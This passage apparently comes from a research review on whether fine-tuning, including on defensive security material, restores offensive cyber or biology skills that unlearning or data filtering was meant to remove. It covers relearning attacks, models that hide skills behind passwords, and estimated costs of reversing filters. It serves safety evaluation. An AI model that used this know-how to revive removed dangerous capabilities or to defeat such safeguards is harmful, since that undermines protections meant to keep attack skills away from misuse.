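Dividing the unlearned model's gain by the reference model's gain works badly when the reference hardly improves. In the invented example, the unlearned model gains 30 points, so the ratio is 7.5 if the reference gains 4 points and 30 if it gains 1, although the two cases are practically the same. Subtracting the reference gain instead gives 26 and 29 points. The difference is the safer measure for exploitation, where a reference model might gain almost nothing from training on advisories.

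R is unstable when unlearning lowered the score only slightly. RMU lowered Zephyr-7B's WMDP-cyber score by 15.8 points, so a gain of just 5 points would give an R of 0.32. Gains are also hard to compare between unlearning methods that leave models with different starting scores. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* deals with this by saving the model after every unlearning pass, attacking every saved version, and comparing versions that scored nearly the same on the forgotten material before the attack.

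The reference may also start above guessing. In the test with invented authors, *Scalable and Robust LLM Unlearning by Correcting Responses with Retrieved Exclusions* (2025) finds that a considerable portion of the replies from a model trained on everything except the forget set still contained the supposedly missing information. A reference that programs well would likewise trigger some flaws from their descriptions alone, as GPT-4.1 did in CyberGym.

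### An experiment that could tell the causes apart

What follows is a design. Nobody appears to have run it on security material, and the nearest existing experiments are the ones with images.

The experimenter needs to put three models through the same fine-tuning: the original, the unlearned one, and a reference never exposed to the offensive material. Recovered skill and newly taught skill should produce different patterns of results across the three.

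| Cause | Unlearned model | Never-exposed reference | Original model | Further sign |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden skill uncovered | Large gain, often from little data | Little gain | Little gain | The gain spreads to kinds of attack that the data never touched |
| Skill taught | Gain | Similar gain | Gain, unless it already knew the material | The gain grows with the data and centres on the flaws it describes |
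| General ability improved | Gain | Gain, if it had the same weakness | Gain, if it had the same weakness | Ordinary code works as well, and scores on other tests rise too |
| Refusals weakened | Gain | Gain, if it had the same refusal training | Gain, if it used to refuse | Fewer refusals, with the same success rate on attempted tasks |

Fine-tuning the original model measures what the data adds when there is nothing to recover. If its attack score rises from 60% to 70%, the defensive material taught it something, made it a better programmer or made it refuse less often, and probably did the same for the unlearned model. But subtracting those 10 points from the unlearned model's gain would not accurately measure recovered skill, because a model that starts at 60% has less to learn than one that starts at 20%.

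The reference has to match the original model closely. If it programs worse, it will probably learn less from diffs, and excess recovery will look too large. If its developer filtered out defensive text along with the offensive text, the fine-tuning will introduce it to the whole subject, so its gain will be too large and the excess too small. *Deep Ignorance* illustrates the effort a close match requires. Its biology models share an architecture, and each has 6.9 billion weights and was trained on 550 billion tokens. They differ in whether a filter removed documents related to biological threats. In the main phase of training, the filter removed about 8% of documents.

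Each model then needs several kinds of fine-tuning data:

- Unrelated text, such as encyclopedia articles, to see whether any text at all would do.
- Ordinary code. This should include patch diffs for bugs with no security consequences, so that the form is the same and only the security content is missing.
- Secure-coding guides, advisories, patch diffs and contest write-ups, each in a separate run. A mixture could not show which of them mattered.
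- The forget set itself, to confirm that the procedure can restore the skill at all.

A security experiment could also vary the number of diffs, as Siddiqui and colleagues did when they repeated their attack with 0, 10 and 100 of the forgotten photographs added to the training data. Scores should rise early and level off near the original if training uncovers an old skill, but keep rising with more examples if it teaches a new one. Following Yoon and colleagues, the experimenter should give every dataset the same number of training steps and test the model throughout training, but choose the stopping point on one set of tasks and report results on another.

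Three models, seven kinds of data, three sizes and five repetitions make 315 fine-tuning runs. The repetitions are worthwhile because an attack that fails with one random seed may succeed with another. Qi and colleagues repeated three attacks on TAR five times each, changing only the random seed. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of these attacks failed and the third partly succeeded, reaching about 45% on WMDP's biology questions. For each attack, the best of the five repetitions exceeded 60%, close to the original model's score.

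The test can be a larger source of error than the training. In the invented example, excess recovery is 26 points. If the test has 40 tasks, like Cybench, the margin of error is roughly 27 points because the formula combines four uncertain scores, so the result would be just compatible with no excess recovery. With 1,507 tasks, as in CyberGym, the margin falls to about 4 points. Giving every model the same tasks usually narrows it further. Unfortunately, the tests closest to real exploitation have few tasks, and ExploitBench has only 41.

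For each run, the experimenter should record how far each attack got, how many tasks the model refused, and its scores in programming and defensive knowledge. The defensive score matters because RMU damaged introductory security knowledge in the models that Li and colleagues tested. Defensive fine-tuning would repair that damage, which the reference never had, so some of the excess might be recovered legitimate knowledge.

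Suitable references are rare. Without one, an experimenter can leave a class of flaw out of the fine-tuning material, much as Deeb and Roger held back some of their facts. For example, they could make the model unlearn attacks that exploit overlong messages or careless login checks, fine-tune it only on defensive material about overlong messages, and then test it on login checks. The material couldn't have directly taught any improvement there, because it doesn't cover login checks. If the password-locked models are a guide, restoring one suppressed skill could also restore a related one.

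An improvement could still come from habits that carry over from one class to another, such as looking for places where a program trusts its input. Deeb and Roger excluded skills from their own test for a similar reason. So the gain on login checks is best read as an upper limit on how much hidden skill the training uncovered there. Choosing two classes with little in common and subtracting the gain from training on ordinary code both bring the limit closer to the true figure.

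### School mathematics and forgotten biology

A small 2026 probing study applied the unrelated-text control to biology. It took six public versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, each made to unlearn WMDP's biology material by a different method, and fine-tuned them on school mathematics problems. These contain no biology, so newly taught biology can't explain a higher biology score. The original model's biology score was 73.2%. The recovery fractions below are calculated from the study's scores, and the last column shows the change in points on MMLU, a broad academic exam.

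| Unlearning method | Biology score before | Biology score after | R | Change on MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RMU | 28.1% | 69.5% | 0.92 | −3.3 |
| ILU-RMU (a variant of RMU) | 34.0% | 57.8% | 0.61 | −5.9 |
| NPO | 26.8% | 49.3% | 0.48 | −1.8 |
| NPO-ILU (a variant of NPO) | 27.2% | 44.3% | 0.37 | +2.4 |
| IDK-AP | 35.2% | 40.4% | 0.14 | −6.2 |
| Gradient difference | 26.4% | 54.1% | 0.59 | +29.8 |

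The biology score rose in all six models, but the model unlearned by gradient difference also gained almost 30 points on MMLU. Unlearning had badly damaged that model, and the mathematics training probably repaired its general ability. In the other five, general ability barely changed or fell, so general improvement does not explain the rise in their biology scores.

A correct multiple-choice answer does not always show knowledge, however. The study also tried to restore the models' biology knowledge by deleting a direction from their activations, then examined the explanations two of the models gave for answers that had changed from wrong to right. In the RMU model, 40% of these explanations supported the answer, 23% gave the right letter without supporting it, and 37% contradicted it or made no sense. In the ILU-RMU model, 47% supported the answer. A smaller check after the mathematics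 fine-tuning found a similar pattern, although the person judging the explanations knew which condition each answer came from.

On questions the same two models had answered correctly all along, their explanations held up only 63% and 60% of the time, compared with 40% and 47% for the recovered answers. Much of the bad reasoning therefore comes from damage that unlearning did to the models, and the shortfall in the recovered answers is smaller than it first appears. Some of the recovery was real, but R alone overstated it.

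The study also tested whether refusals explained the ILU-RMU model's low biology score. Deleting the direction that controlled refusals cut the model's refusal rate on harmful requests from 98% to 0% but did not improve the score, so refusals evidently weren't the cause. This may not carry over to exploitation, because a model is more likely to refuse to attack a program than to answer a multiple-choice question.

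Fine-tuning on mathematics alone restored between 14% and 92% of the lost biology score, depending on the unlearning method. This wide range is the most useful result for assessing defensive material. If a security experiment found that patch diffs restored 60% of a lost skill, the experimenter could not attribute the recovery to anything specific to patch diffs without also testing mathematics.

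### "It came back, so it was only suppressed"

Qi and colleagues state the reasoning behind this inference most clearly. If a model has truly unlearned something, training it on data that contains no information about that thing should not bring it back. They fine-tuned the TAR model on the retain set, text that it was never supposed to forget, and largely recovered its score on the biology questions. The inference depends on three premises:

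1. The higher score reflects the skill. The mathematics study shows how much can go wrong here, since fewer than half of the recovered answers it examined came with sound reasoning. For exploitation, running the attacks settles most of this. A working exploit is hard to produce by luck or by knowing the format of the test, though counting refusals is still necessary.

2. The training data did not supply the skill. This is nearly certain for mathematics and doubtful for defensive material, especially contest write-ups.

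3. A skill that the data did not supply must have been in the weights already. This holds for arbitrary facts, such as a birth year. It is weaker for skills, which a model can assemble from other things it knows.

A serious objection to the third premise is that a capable model might work out an attack from text that contains no attacks. Siddiqui and colleagues similarly argue that language models in general can infer things beyond their training data, so some of the knowledge a tester extracts does not show that unlearning failed. That is partly why they chose to study image classifiers.

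Comparison with the reference model addresses most of this objection. The reference model can read the same text and make the same inferences, so the subtraction removes whatever both models can work out. An excess of 26 points would mean that the unlearned model had an advantage that the text and general intelligence don't explain, and the most likely source is what remained of its earlier training.

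Even then, "only suppressed" may be too strong. The weights might hold fragments that make the skill quick to relearn, without holding most of what produces it. Fine-tuning on small amounts of data helps distinguish these cases. If the unlearned model recovers almost fully after a few diffs and the reference doesn't improve, the unlearned model had little data from which to rebuild the skill, so most of the skill was probably intact. If recovery takes thousands of diffs and the unlearned model only stays ahead of the reference, fragments are a better explanation.

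### "It did not come back, so it was removed"

This inference is weaker because a skill can fail to return for many reasons. It also needs three premises, each of which has failed in published experiments.

1. Unlearning had changed something. *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* applied a relearning attack to 11 versions of Llama-3.1-8B that had supposedly unlearned WMDP's biology and cyber material. Some versions did not respond because unlearning had barely altered them, so there was nothing to recover.

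2. The model could still have shown the skill. Other versions in the same experiment recovered little because unlearning had destroyed their general behaviour. The versions that had changed mainly in how they handled the forgotten subjects recovered a great deal: 27 points for RMU and 30 for a variant of it. Mandal and Gottwald's results include an extreme case. The image generator that had unlearned by gradient ascent had a relearning ratio of exactly 0, the best possible score for resistance, but its images were unrecognisable.

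3. The fine-tuning would have revived the skill if it had been there. Tamirisa and colleagues fine-tuned a TAR model on economics text, and its biology score hardly moved. This looked like a sign of removal until Qi and colleagues recovered most of the score with the retain set. They traced part of TAR's resistance to the first few training steps, where abnormally large updates seemed to break the model. Small changes to the training procedure got around the problem. Greenblatt and colleagues likewise found that fine-tuning may not reveal hidden abilities reliably without good demonstrations. A defensive guide is a poor demonstration of an attack, so a failure to restore exploitation skill with guides would be weak evidence of removal.

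A defender of the inference could reply that this standard is impossible to meet. Nobody can try every dataset and training method, so if failed attempts never count as evidence, no developer could show that a skill is gone.

But a failed attempt to recover a skill is still some evidence that the skill is gone, and a better attempt gives stronger evidence. An experimenter can test how good a recovery procedure is by running it on a model known to hide the skill, such as one locked with a password by the method of Greenblatt and colleagues. If the procedure restores the skill in the locked model but not in the unlearned one, that supports the conclusion that unlearning removed it. The support is stronger if the unlearned model still programs well and the experimenter has repeated the attempt with different random seeds.

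The claim should also be limited to what the attempts covered. Qi and colleagues compare this to a rating for safes, which certifies that a safe withstands an expert with a specified set of common tools for 15 minutes. A developer could similarly report that exploitation skill did not return within a certain amount of training on advisories, diffs and guides. A security team that only wants to fine-tune a model on its own advisories could rely on such a report, because the team isn't trying to defeat the safeguard and its training run will be much like the average test run. Someone who has downloaded the weights to recover the skill can keep trying until one run works, so in that case the best result across all attempts matters more than the average.

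If unlearning has removed the skill, the unlearned model should learn from defensive material about as fast as the never-exposed reference does, so excess recovery should be close to zero. In experiments on handwritten digits, Mandal and Gottwald found that unlearned generators learned much more slowly than the reference, and they took this as a sign of successful unlearning. The result is equally consistent with unlearning having made the models harder to train. A security model that gains 4 points from a set of diffs when the reference gains 25 may therefore be damaged, or it may still have a block that further training could remove.

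## Evidence on exploitation skill

The recoveries described so far mostly involve facts, and the argument that defensive fine-tuning would restore exploitation skill depends on skills returning in the same way. To test this directly, researchers would need to unlearn a model's offensive cyber ability, fine-tune the model on defensive security material, and then have it attempt an attack. No published study appears to have done all three, though several have done some of them.

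Hu and colleagues made models unlearn cyber knowledge and then fine-tuned them on harmless background text, but they tested the models only with questions. One question describes an exploit that works while a debugger (a tool for pausing and inspecting a running program) is attached, but crashes without it. A model can answer by recalling that a debugger changes how a program sits in memory. To repair the exploit, it would have to measure the difference on that machine, correct for it, and rerun the attack to check whether it worked.

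OpenAI fine-tuned a version of its open-weight gpt-oss model as an attacker might, but the model had not undergone unlearning. It named the result cybermax and assembled more than 100 capture-the-flag challenges as a test. The *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) omits cybermax from the university-level results because cybermax's training data included those challenges. An experiment that fine-tuned a model on contest write-ups would have the same problem unless it tested the model on contests the write-ups did not cover.

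The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), on Meta's programming model, gives a reason to distrust low contest scores. The tested models sometimes described in general terms how to solve a challenge without using their tools to solve it. Meta's evaluators suspect that safety training caused this. They say a fuller test of offensive ability would include malicious fine-tuning, which they plan for future reports.

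### From facts to skills

Exploiting a flaw takes code reading, debugging, planning and tool use, all of which a developer must preserve to keep a model useful for coding. Unlearning can therefore target only the part of exploitation that ordinary engineering doesn't need. If that part is small, restoring a little knowledge could restore most of the skill, but if it is large, a model could recover many facts and still fail at almost every attack.

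In an invented example, an attack takes eight steps, and the model has to get all of them right. It gets each engineering step right 95% of the time. Its success rate on each offensive step is 90% before unlearning and 30% afterwards. Fine-tuning on harmless text then raises that rate to 60%, recovering half of the loss. The chance of completing the attack is the product of the eight probabilities.

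| Make-up of the attack | Before unlearning | After unlearning | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six engineering steps, two offensive steps | 60% | 7% | 26% |
| Two engineering steps, six offensive steps | 48% | 0.1% | 4% |

Fine-tuning restored half of the lost knowledge whether two steps of an attack were offensive or six. It restored about 38% of the lost attack success with two offensive steps and about 9% with six. Recovery measured on exam questions can therefore greatly overstate the recovery of a skill.

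Simulated multi-step attacks show a similar gap between making progress and finishing. UK AISI / CAISI ran Kimi K3 ten times through a simulated 32-step attack on a company network. It reached step 17 on average and finished once. The most capable American models reached step 28.5 on average.

The example underestimates the unlearned model because it doesn't allow retries. An exam question allows one answer and gives no feedback, but an agent that runs its attack can see the program crash in the wrong place and correct its guess. Suppose the agent gets three tries at each of two offensive steps and can tell when it has succeeded. A 30% chance of success per try becomes 1 − 0.7³, or about 66%, per step. The unlearned model then completes 32% of attacks and the original model completes 73%, so unlearning cuts success by a little over half, compared with nearly nine-tenths without retries.

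Some forgotten facts also matter less to an agent that can look them up. An agent can use a debugger to find where a program stores its data, but it can't find an invented author's birthplace by running a program. Question-answering results may therefore overstate both how much skill unlearning removes and how much fine-tuning restores.

### Models trained on security text and on attacks

Several groups have used security material to fine-tune models that had not undergone unlearning. Their results show what the material itself can teach. A recovery experiment would have to subtract that gain to isolate the capability that fine-tuning restored.

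MiST, a pair of models with 8 and 32 billion weights, is the closest match to defensive fine-tuning. Ovadia, Ben Zaken and colleagues (*MiST*, 2026) began with a small, expert-checked collection of vulnerability records, catalogues of weaknesses, detection rules, and guidance from standards bodies. A language model rewrote these documents as textbook chapters, blog posts, questions and answers, and conversations. The researchers used this material in mid-training, a stage between original training and final fine-tuning, and again in the final fine-tuning. Average accuracy on security tests rose by 13.1 points for the smaller model and 8.6 for the larger one.

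The tests covered threat intelligence, security exams and spotting vulnerable code, and none required carrying out an attack. The collection was not purely defensive, since it included public catalogues of attackers' techniques and Atomic Red Team, a set of small tests that imitate attacks so that defenders can check their alarms.

The MiST models were a better starting point than the ordinary models for later training on particular security tasks, which could matter for recovery. If the same held for attack tasks, training on defensive text could help a model learn exploitation faster without making it any better at exploitation beforehand. Nobody appears to have tested this. An attack test run straight after the defensive training would not detect the effect.

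RedSage, another security model, relies on much more raw text. Ovadia and colleagues describe it as combining further training on a large body of security documents with generated conversations. They argue that a model can learn more from a small, carefully rewritten collection than from a larger raw one. A security team with only a few thousand advisories could rewrite them in the same way to get much more training out of them.

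The other studies included attacks in the training data:

- *CyberFactory* (2026) turns public records of past flaws into exercises in producing a proof of concept, writing a patch and answering questions.
- *Cyber-Zero* (2025) uses published contest write-ups to generate imitation logs of an agent solving the challenges, without running any of them.
- *Training Language Model Agents to Find Vulnerabilities with CTF-Dojo* (2025) uses logs of agents that really did solve contest challenges.
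- *Feyospace-v1* includes a separate experiment that fine-tuned a model only on the part of its data concerned with exploits.

| Source | Training data | Gain in points | Did the test require an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ovadia and colleagues | Rewritten records, catalogues and guidance | 13.1 (8 billion weights), 8.6 (32 billion) | No |
| *CyberFactory* | Proofs of concept, patches, questions | 28.5 | Apparently as far as the proof of concept |
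| *Cyber-Zero* | 9,464 imitation logs | 11.4 on average | Yes, contests |
| CTF-Dojo | 486 logs of successful attempts | 9.9 (from 22.0% to 31.9%) | Yes, contests |
| *Feyospace-v1* | Exploit examples | 6.1 (from 13.0% to 19.1%) | Yes, steps towards a working exploit |

The gains in the table come from different tests, so their sizes aren't comparable. Every model that got better at attacking had trained on attacks, and nobody tested whether models trained mostly on defensive text could carry out an attack. *CyberFactory* comes closest to testing the effect of defensive material because its training data includes patches, but the data also includes proofs of concept, so it's unclear how much of its 28.5-point gain came from the patches.

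In the CTF-Dojo experiment, the 32-billion-parameter model improved almost linearly as the number of training logs increased from 0 to 486. The two smaller models followed much the same pattern, apart from one irregular result. The steady improvement suggests that training on the logs taught the skill rather than uncovering a hidden one.

At that rate, a model of this size that has unlearned nothing would gain about one point from 50 logs, which gives a rough baseline for a recovery experiment. If a similar model unlearned its offensive skill and regained ten points from 50 logs, new learning would be an unlikely explanation for the gain. The baseline applies to records of successful attacks, and 50 secure-coding guides would presumably add less.

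*Cyber-Zero* also has evidence against the idea that coding skill carries over to attacks. It tested agents that other researchers had fine-tuned for complex software engineering, and they did badly on security contests. The paper argues that debugging and code completion don't provide the deeper exploration and specialised tool use that security requires. But an inspection of the failures found that the agents often couldn't follow the test's instructions, which suggests that they had adapted too closely to their engineering tasks. This is weak evidence about transfer, because such agents would fail whether or not they had the skill. Much larger models have since improved greatly at exploitation while their developers trained them mainly on other things.

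### Discovery training in GLM-5.3

The most striking case is GLM-5.3, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in August 2026. According to its model card, *GLM-5.3*, it has the same base model as its predecessor, GLM-5.2, and all the improvement comes from post-training, the training done after the base model is trained. Its score on ExploitBench, which measures progress through the steps towards taking over Chrome's JavaScript engine, rose from 24.4% to 54.4%. If every flaw carries the full 16 marks, the average rose from about four marks per flaw to nearly nine.

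That score doesn't show how many attacks GLM-5.3 completed, since Kimi K3 reached 32% without completing any. On ExploitGym, which gives no partial credit, GLM-5.3 succeeded in 130 of 869 tasks in six hours of working time, compared with 39 for GLM-5.2.

Outside evaluations confirm the improvement. UK AISI / CAISI measured GLM-5.2 at 24%, which matches Z.ai's own figure. Japan's AI Safety Institute rated GLM-5.3 more than twice as capable as its predecessor at developing attack code, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026). Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai, found that GLM-5.3 could build complete exploits without human help (*GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, 2026).

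The cause is much harder to establish. *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that Z.ai added data and simulated workspaces that rewarded the model for finding flaws. Finding flaws is a defensive task, at least when the finder reports them. The model got better at this, as intended, but its ability to exploit flaws improved far more than Z.ai had aimed for. If discovery training caused this, a developer could restore exploitation skill with training that looks entirely defensive.

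At least two other explanations are possible. One is general improvement, because Z.ai also gave GLM-5.3 a larger and more varied set of engineering tasks. Its score on Terminal-Bench 3.0, a test of long command-line tasks that is not specifically about attacks, rose from 4.6% to 28.3%, a larger proportional increase than on ExploitBench.

The other is that some of the training rewarded exploitation itself. The same article attributes the unexpected gains to the model pursuing rewards for exploiting vulnerabilities, although elsewhere it says the rewards were for finding them. Finding and exploiting are hard to separate in practice, because a reliable way to confirm a flaw is to trigger it, which is the first part of an attack. KrASIA's *Z.ai says GLM-5.3 nears Anthropic in cyber defense as coding gains accelerate* instead reports that Z.ai did not train a dedicated security model and that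 the ability appeared as reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) expanded. Z.ai hasn't disclosed the training data specific to GLM-5.3, so outsiders can't tell which account is right.

The gains were small at the start of the chain and large at the end. On CyberGym, which stops at the crash, the score rose only from 77.2% to 84.5%. This pattern does not by itself show a specific gain in exploitation skill, because general improvement would produce the same pattern. If a model's success at each step rises from 80% to 90%, its success on a seven-step task rises from 21% to 48%, and on a ten-step task from 11% to 35%.

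This calculation is simplified, since agents can retry and ExploitBench awards partial marks. It still means that a doubled exploitation score is poor evidence of special training in exploitation or of a hidden skill emerging, though it doesn't show that general improvement caused the doubling.

GLM-5.3 is also an uncertain guide to what happens when a security team fine-tunes a model on documents. Z.ai had its model attempt tasks and scored the results with automatic graders, while a folder of patch diffs only gives a model text to predict. Practice with feedback can improve steps that no document describes, such as recovering from a failed attempt. A team that trains its model to find flaws through trial and reward is doing something much closer to what Z.ai did.

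Repeating the training without the security data and comparing the results would separate these causes. Moonshot AI has done something close to this with another model.

### Leaving security data out

Moonshot released Kimi K3.1 Pro, the successor to Kimi K3, in October 2026. During development, the company found that the model's ability to find and exploit flaws rose steadily with post-training. It traced the rise to security content in its general mid-training data and security tasks in its reinforcement learning. Moonshot removed both for the open-weight release but kept the general coding tasks (Maier, 2026, *Kimi K3.1 Pro*).

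Moonshot measured the effect on an internal benchmark of recently disclosed flaws in software such as the Linux kernel, with protections switched on. The agent received the source code, the compiled program and a short hint, and had to get its own code running on the target. A version trained with the security data solved 90.5% of the tasks within three attempts, compared with 81.0% for the released model. Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that Moonshot scored Kimi K3 at 33.3% and DeepSeek's open model V4.1-Flash at 85.7% on the same test.

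All four scores match a whole number of tasks solved out of 21 (19, 17, 7 and 18), so the benchmark probably has 21 tasks or a small multiple of 21. If it has 21, the model trained without the security data solved two fewer tasks. Two training runs on identical data could easily differ by that much, so the comparison is weak evidence that removing the data had any effect.

It could also understate the effect, because allowing three attempts pushes strong models towards the top of the scale. The unrestricted model solves nearly every task, which leaves little room to measure how much better it is. If every task were equally hard and every attempt independent, scores of 90.5% and 81.0% would correspond to single-attempt success rates of about 54% and 42%. These figures are only illustrative, because tasks differ in difficulty.

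The comparison with Kimi K3, which K3.1 Pro builds on, is more informative. The version of K3.1 Pro trained with security data gained 57.2 points over K3. The released version gained 47.7 points, or 83% as much, without that data. Most of the improvement in exploitation evidently came from general training, unless much security material got past Moonshot's filter. A filter that removes text about attacks could easily miss a coding task that involves repairing a memory error.

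Moonshot left security data out of two late stages of training, but whatever K3 had learned about security in its original training remained, so this isn't a test of unlearning. No one appears to have fine-tuned the released model on security material to see whether that removes the difference. Moonshot is well placed to try, because it has the same model with and without the late security data. But the two versions may differ by only two tasks, so it would need a harder test first.

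Anthropic has taken a related approach with some Claude models, including Opus 4.7. When it released that model, it said it had "experimented with efforts to differentially reduce" cyber capabilities during training, but it didn't specify the method or the size of the effect in that statement. Opus 4.7's cyber capabilities were less advanced than Mythos Preview's, but it was also less capable in general, so the comparison doesn't show whether the efforts worked.

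Anthropic avoided training Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, directly on offensive tasks. The model's cyber performance still rose, which the company attributed to broader improvements, according to Quartz (2026). Anthropic also said that Claude Sonnet 5's cyber skill probably emerged from general ability. These statements agree with Moonshot's comparison, and the companies had no obvious reason to coordinate them, though both have some interest in presenting the ability as an unplanned by-product.

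In Anthropic's tests on open-source software, Opus 5 found flaws almost as often as Mythos 5, Anthropic's most capable cyber model at the time (79.4% against 80%). But it turned them into working exploits on 4 challenges, compared with 13 for Mythos 5. SecurityWeek reports that Anthropic describes the gap as a deliberate result of leaving out offensive training. Anthropic later reported that Mythos 5.1 also substantially outperformed Opus 5 on ExploitBench and ExploitGym.

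If the company's explanation is right, leaving out offensive training weakens exploitation far more than discovery. Opus 5 would then be good evidence that exploitation requires some skill beyond general coding. But Mythos 5 may be more reliable at every step. A small advantage per step would hardly show in a test of finding flaws but would compound over the many steps of an exploit. Anthropic would need to compare two versions of the same model, as Moonshot did, to tell these explanations apart.

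Anthropic blocks exploit generation and penetration testing (authorised attacks on a client's systems) in the released Opus 5, SecurityWeek reports. It can do this because it runs the model on its own computers. A developer that publishes weights has to rely on the model's own behaviour, such as refusals. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) reports that Beam, an open-weight model built for coding and agent work, refuses or redirects 88.9% of harmful requests and complies with 81.5% of harmless ones, averaged over categories of harm. These rates don't measure how well Beam would write exploits after someone had fine-tuned the refusals away.

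### Shared skill or little removed

A developer may try to remove exploitation skill from a strong coding model, only to find that the model has it after a little defensive fine-tuning. The skill may have been easy to restore because the model kept nearly all the coding skill that an attack requires, and the fine-tuning supplied the few missing pieces. Or the developer may have removed very little, and the model could have attacked almost as well before the fine-tuning.

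Checking the second explanation requires no fine-tuning. The developer can give the unlearned model tools and several attempts at real exploitation tasks. Multiple-choice results can't replace this check, because an agent can make up for missing facts by experimenting. Kimi K3.1 Pro still solved 81% of the tasks after Moonshot had removed the data, so a later fine-tuning run would have little to restore.

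There is hardly any evidence on whether defensive fine-tuning restores exploitation skill in unlearned models. Unlearning experiments have mostly used small models such as Zephyr-7B, which probably had almost no exploitation skill to lose. Qwen3-32B, a newer model with more than four times as many weights, solved only 5.0% of Cybench's professional contest tasks before *Cyber-Zero* fine-tuned it. If Zephyr-7B failed every attack both after unlearning and after fine-tuning, the result would not show whether fine-tuning can restore lost skill. This may be partly why nobody has run the direct test. It only became worthwhile once open-weight models could complete exploits, and those that can, such as GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro, are recent.

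The shared-skill explanation has better support than it had a year ago. Moonshot's model gained most of its exploitation ability without the security data, and Opus 5 improved without offensive training. These results show that extensive general training can build exploitation skill, but not that a small amount of fine-tuning can complete it. The best figures for small amounts of data come from contest logs, where training on 486 successful attacks added about ten points, a modest gain given that the logs are much closer to exploitation than any advisory or diff.

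Models that already code well may need far less training material. CTF-Dojo's larger models gained more from the same logs than its smaller ones, and the largest had 32 billion weights, compared with 753 billion for GLM-5.3. If the trend continues, the same write-ups would improve a leading open-weight model more than they improved any model in these experiments. A developer could test this by training models of several sizes on the same small set of documents.

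The best place to look for restored offensive capability is the stage between a crash and a working exploit, because a good programmer can often reach the crash without any offensive skill. Opus 5 produced 4 exploits and Mythos 5 produced 13, which suggests that models equally good at finding flaws can still differ a great deal in exploiting them. If an unlearned model moved from 4 exploits towards 13 after fine-tuning on patch diffs alone, and a matched reference model did not, the diffs would have restored a capability that tests of flaw discovery can't detect.

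## Removal meant to survive fine-tuning

Anyone can fine-tune a model once its weights are released, so several groups have designed safeguards meant to make a removed skill hard to restore. They measure how much training an attacker needs to match an unprotected model, or how much the model's score on that skill rises after a fixed amount of training.

Most of this work concerns medicine or biology, because the models that researchers can afford to train from scratch have some medical knowledge but almost no ability to attack software. In nearly every test, the attacker trained the model on the unlearned material or on more text about the same subject. A few tests used unrelated text, and none used defensive security material.

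### Leaving the material out

*Deep Ignorance* filters whole documents out of the training data. A language model extracted keywords from the 24,453 documents in WMDP's biology forget set. Any training document with at least two of these keywords was removed if a small classifier classified it as concerning biological threats. A stricter version removed every document with at least two keywords, without using the classifier. Filtering took less than 1% of the compute needed for training. The filtered models resisted fine-tuning on text about biological threats for up to 10,000 steps and 300 million tokens, over ten times longer than models with safeguards added after training.

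*The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that a fine-tuning run of ten thousand steps takes about ten hours on a single high-end chip and costs about $50. Someone who already had a suitable dataset and knew how to fine-tune a model could reverse the filter for under $100.

They found a similar cost in their own experiments. They trained protein sequence models on data that excluded viral proteins, then fine-tuned them on the excluded sequences. This restored almost all the lost performance. For the largest model, which had 3 billion weights, the most expensive recovery cost between $47 and $79.

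Filtering whole documents is also crude. A long article on network programming might contain one paragraph on taking over a program with an overlong message, and a document filter must either discard the article or keep the paragraph. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford filtered individual tokens instead. They trained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion weights on educational web pages, treating medicine as the subject to leave out and biology as the neighbouring subject to keep. Their classifier judged each token in context, since a word like "virus" can belong to medicine or to computer security. They handled the medical tokens in two ways:

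- Loss masking leaves the tokens in the text, but the model gets no training signal for predicting them.
- Removal replaces them with a placeholder, so the model never sees them.

The largest model trained with removal predicted medical text about as badly as an ordinary model trained with 7,000 times less compute. With document filtering, the figure was about 30 times less. These figures measure how little medicine the models had learned, not how hard it was to teach them medicine afterwards.

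To measure that, Rathi and Radford fine-tuned each model on PubMed, an archive of medical research, until it predicted such text as well as an unfiltered model did. Compared with a model that had unlearned medicine with RMU, the removal model needed 13 times as many tokens, the loss-masking model 3 times as many, and the document-filtered model 1.5 times as many. Removal clearly did best, but RMU is a weak baseline because fine-tuning usually undoes it quickly.

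It is unclear whether filtering holds up better or worse in very large models. As models got larger, the fine-tuning needed for recovery, as a share of the original training, shrank in the medical experiments and grew in the protein experiments. But Maiwald and colleagues gave models of every size the same amount of training data, while Rathi and Radford gave larger models more. Neither group trained a model close in size to a leading open-weight model.

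### Training against the removed documents

Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, start with a document filter but keep some of the removed documents as negative examples:

1. A classifier ranks the training documents by medical content. The highest-ranked documents, which make up 20% of all tokens, leave the training data.
2. The model trains on the rest in the ordinary way.
3. After every 50 training steps, the model takes one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed documents. This makes it slightly worse at predicting them.

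Glarou and Jaggi call the third step suppression, but it differs from the suppression that unlearning produces in a finished model. The filter keeps the model from learning much medicine, and the extra steps counteract what it still picks up from the remaining text.

The attacker fine-tuned each model on PubMed until it predicted medical text as well as an unfiltered model. Glarou and Jaggi chose the attacker's learning rate (the size of each training step) separately for each model, to test every safeguard against the best attack they could find.

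| Safeguard | PubMed tokens needed, 113 million weights | PubMed tokens needed, about 1 billion weights |
|---|---|---|
| Document filtering | 0.13 million | 0.10 million |
| Document filtering, then RMU | 0.17 million | 0.15 million |
| Token filtering | 0.16 million | 0.23 million |
| Document filtering with gradient ascent (DETER) | 0.39 million | 2.09 million |

DETER's advantage over plain document filtering grew from 3-fold in the smallest model to 20-fold in the largest, but every model still recovered. The 2.09 million tokens are about 1.5 million words, or 0.01% of the model's original training data. Token filtering was also less effective here than in Rathi and Radford's experiments. Recovery took about twice as many tokens after token filtering as after document filtering, whereas their figures imply almost nine times as many, though the models and filtering rates differed.

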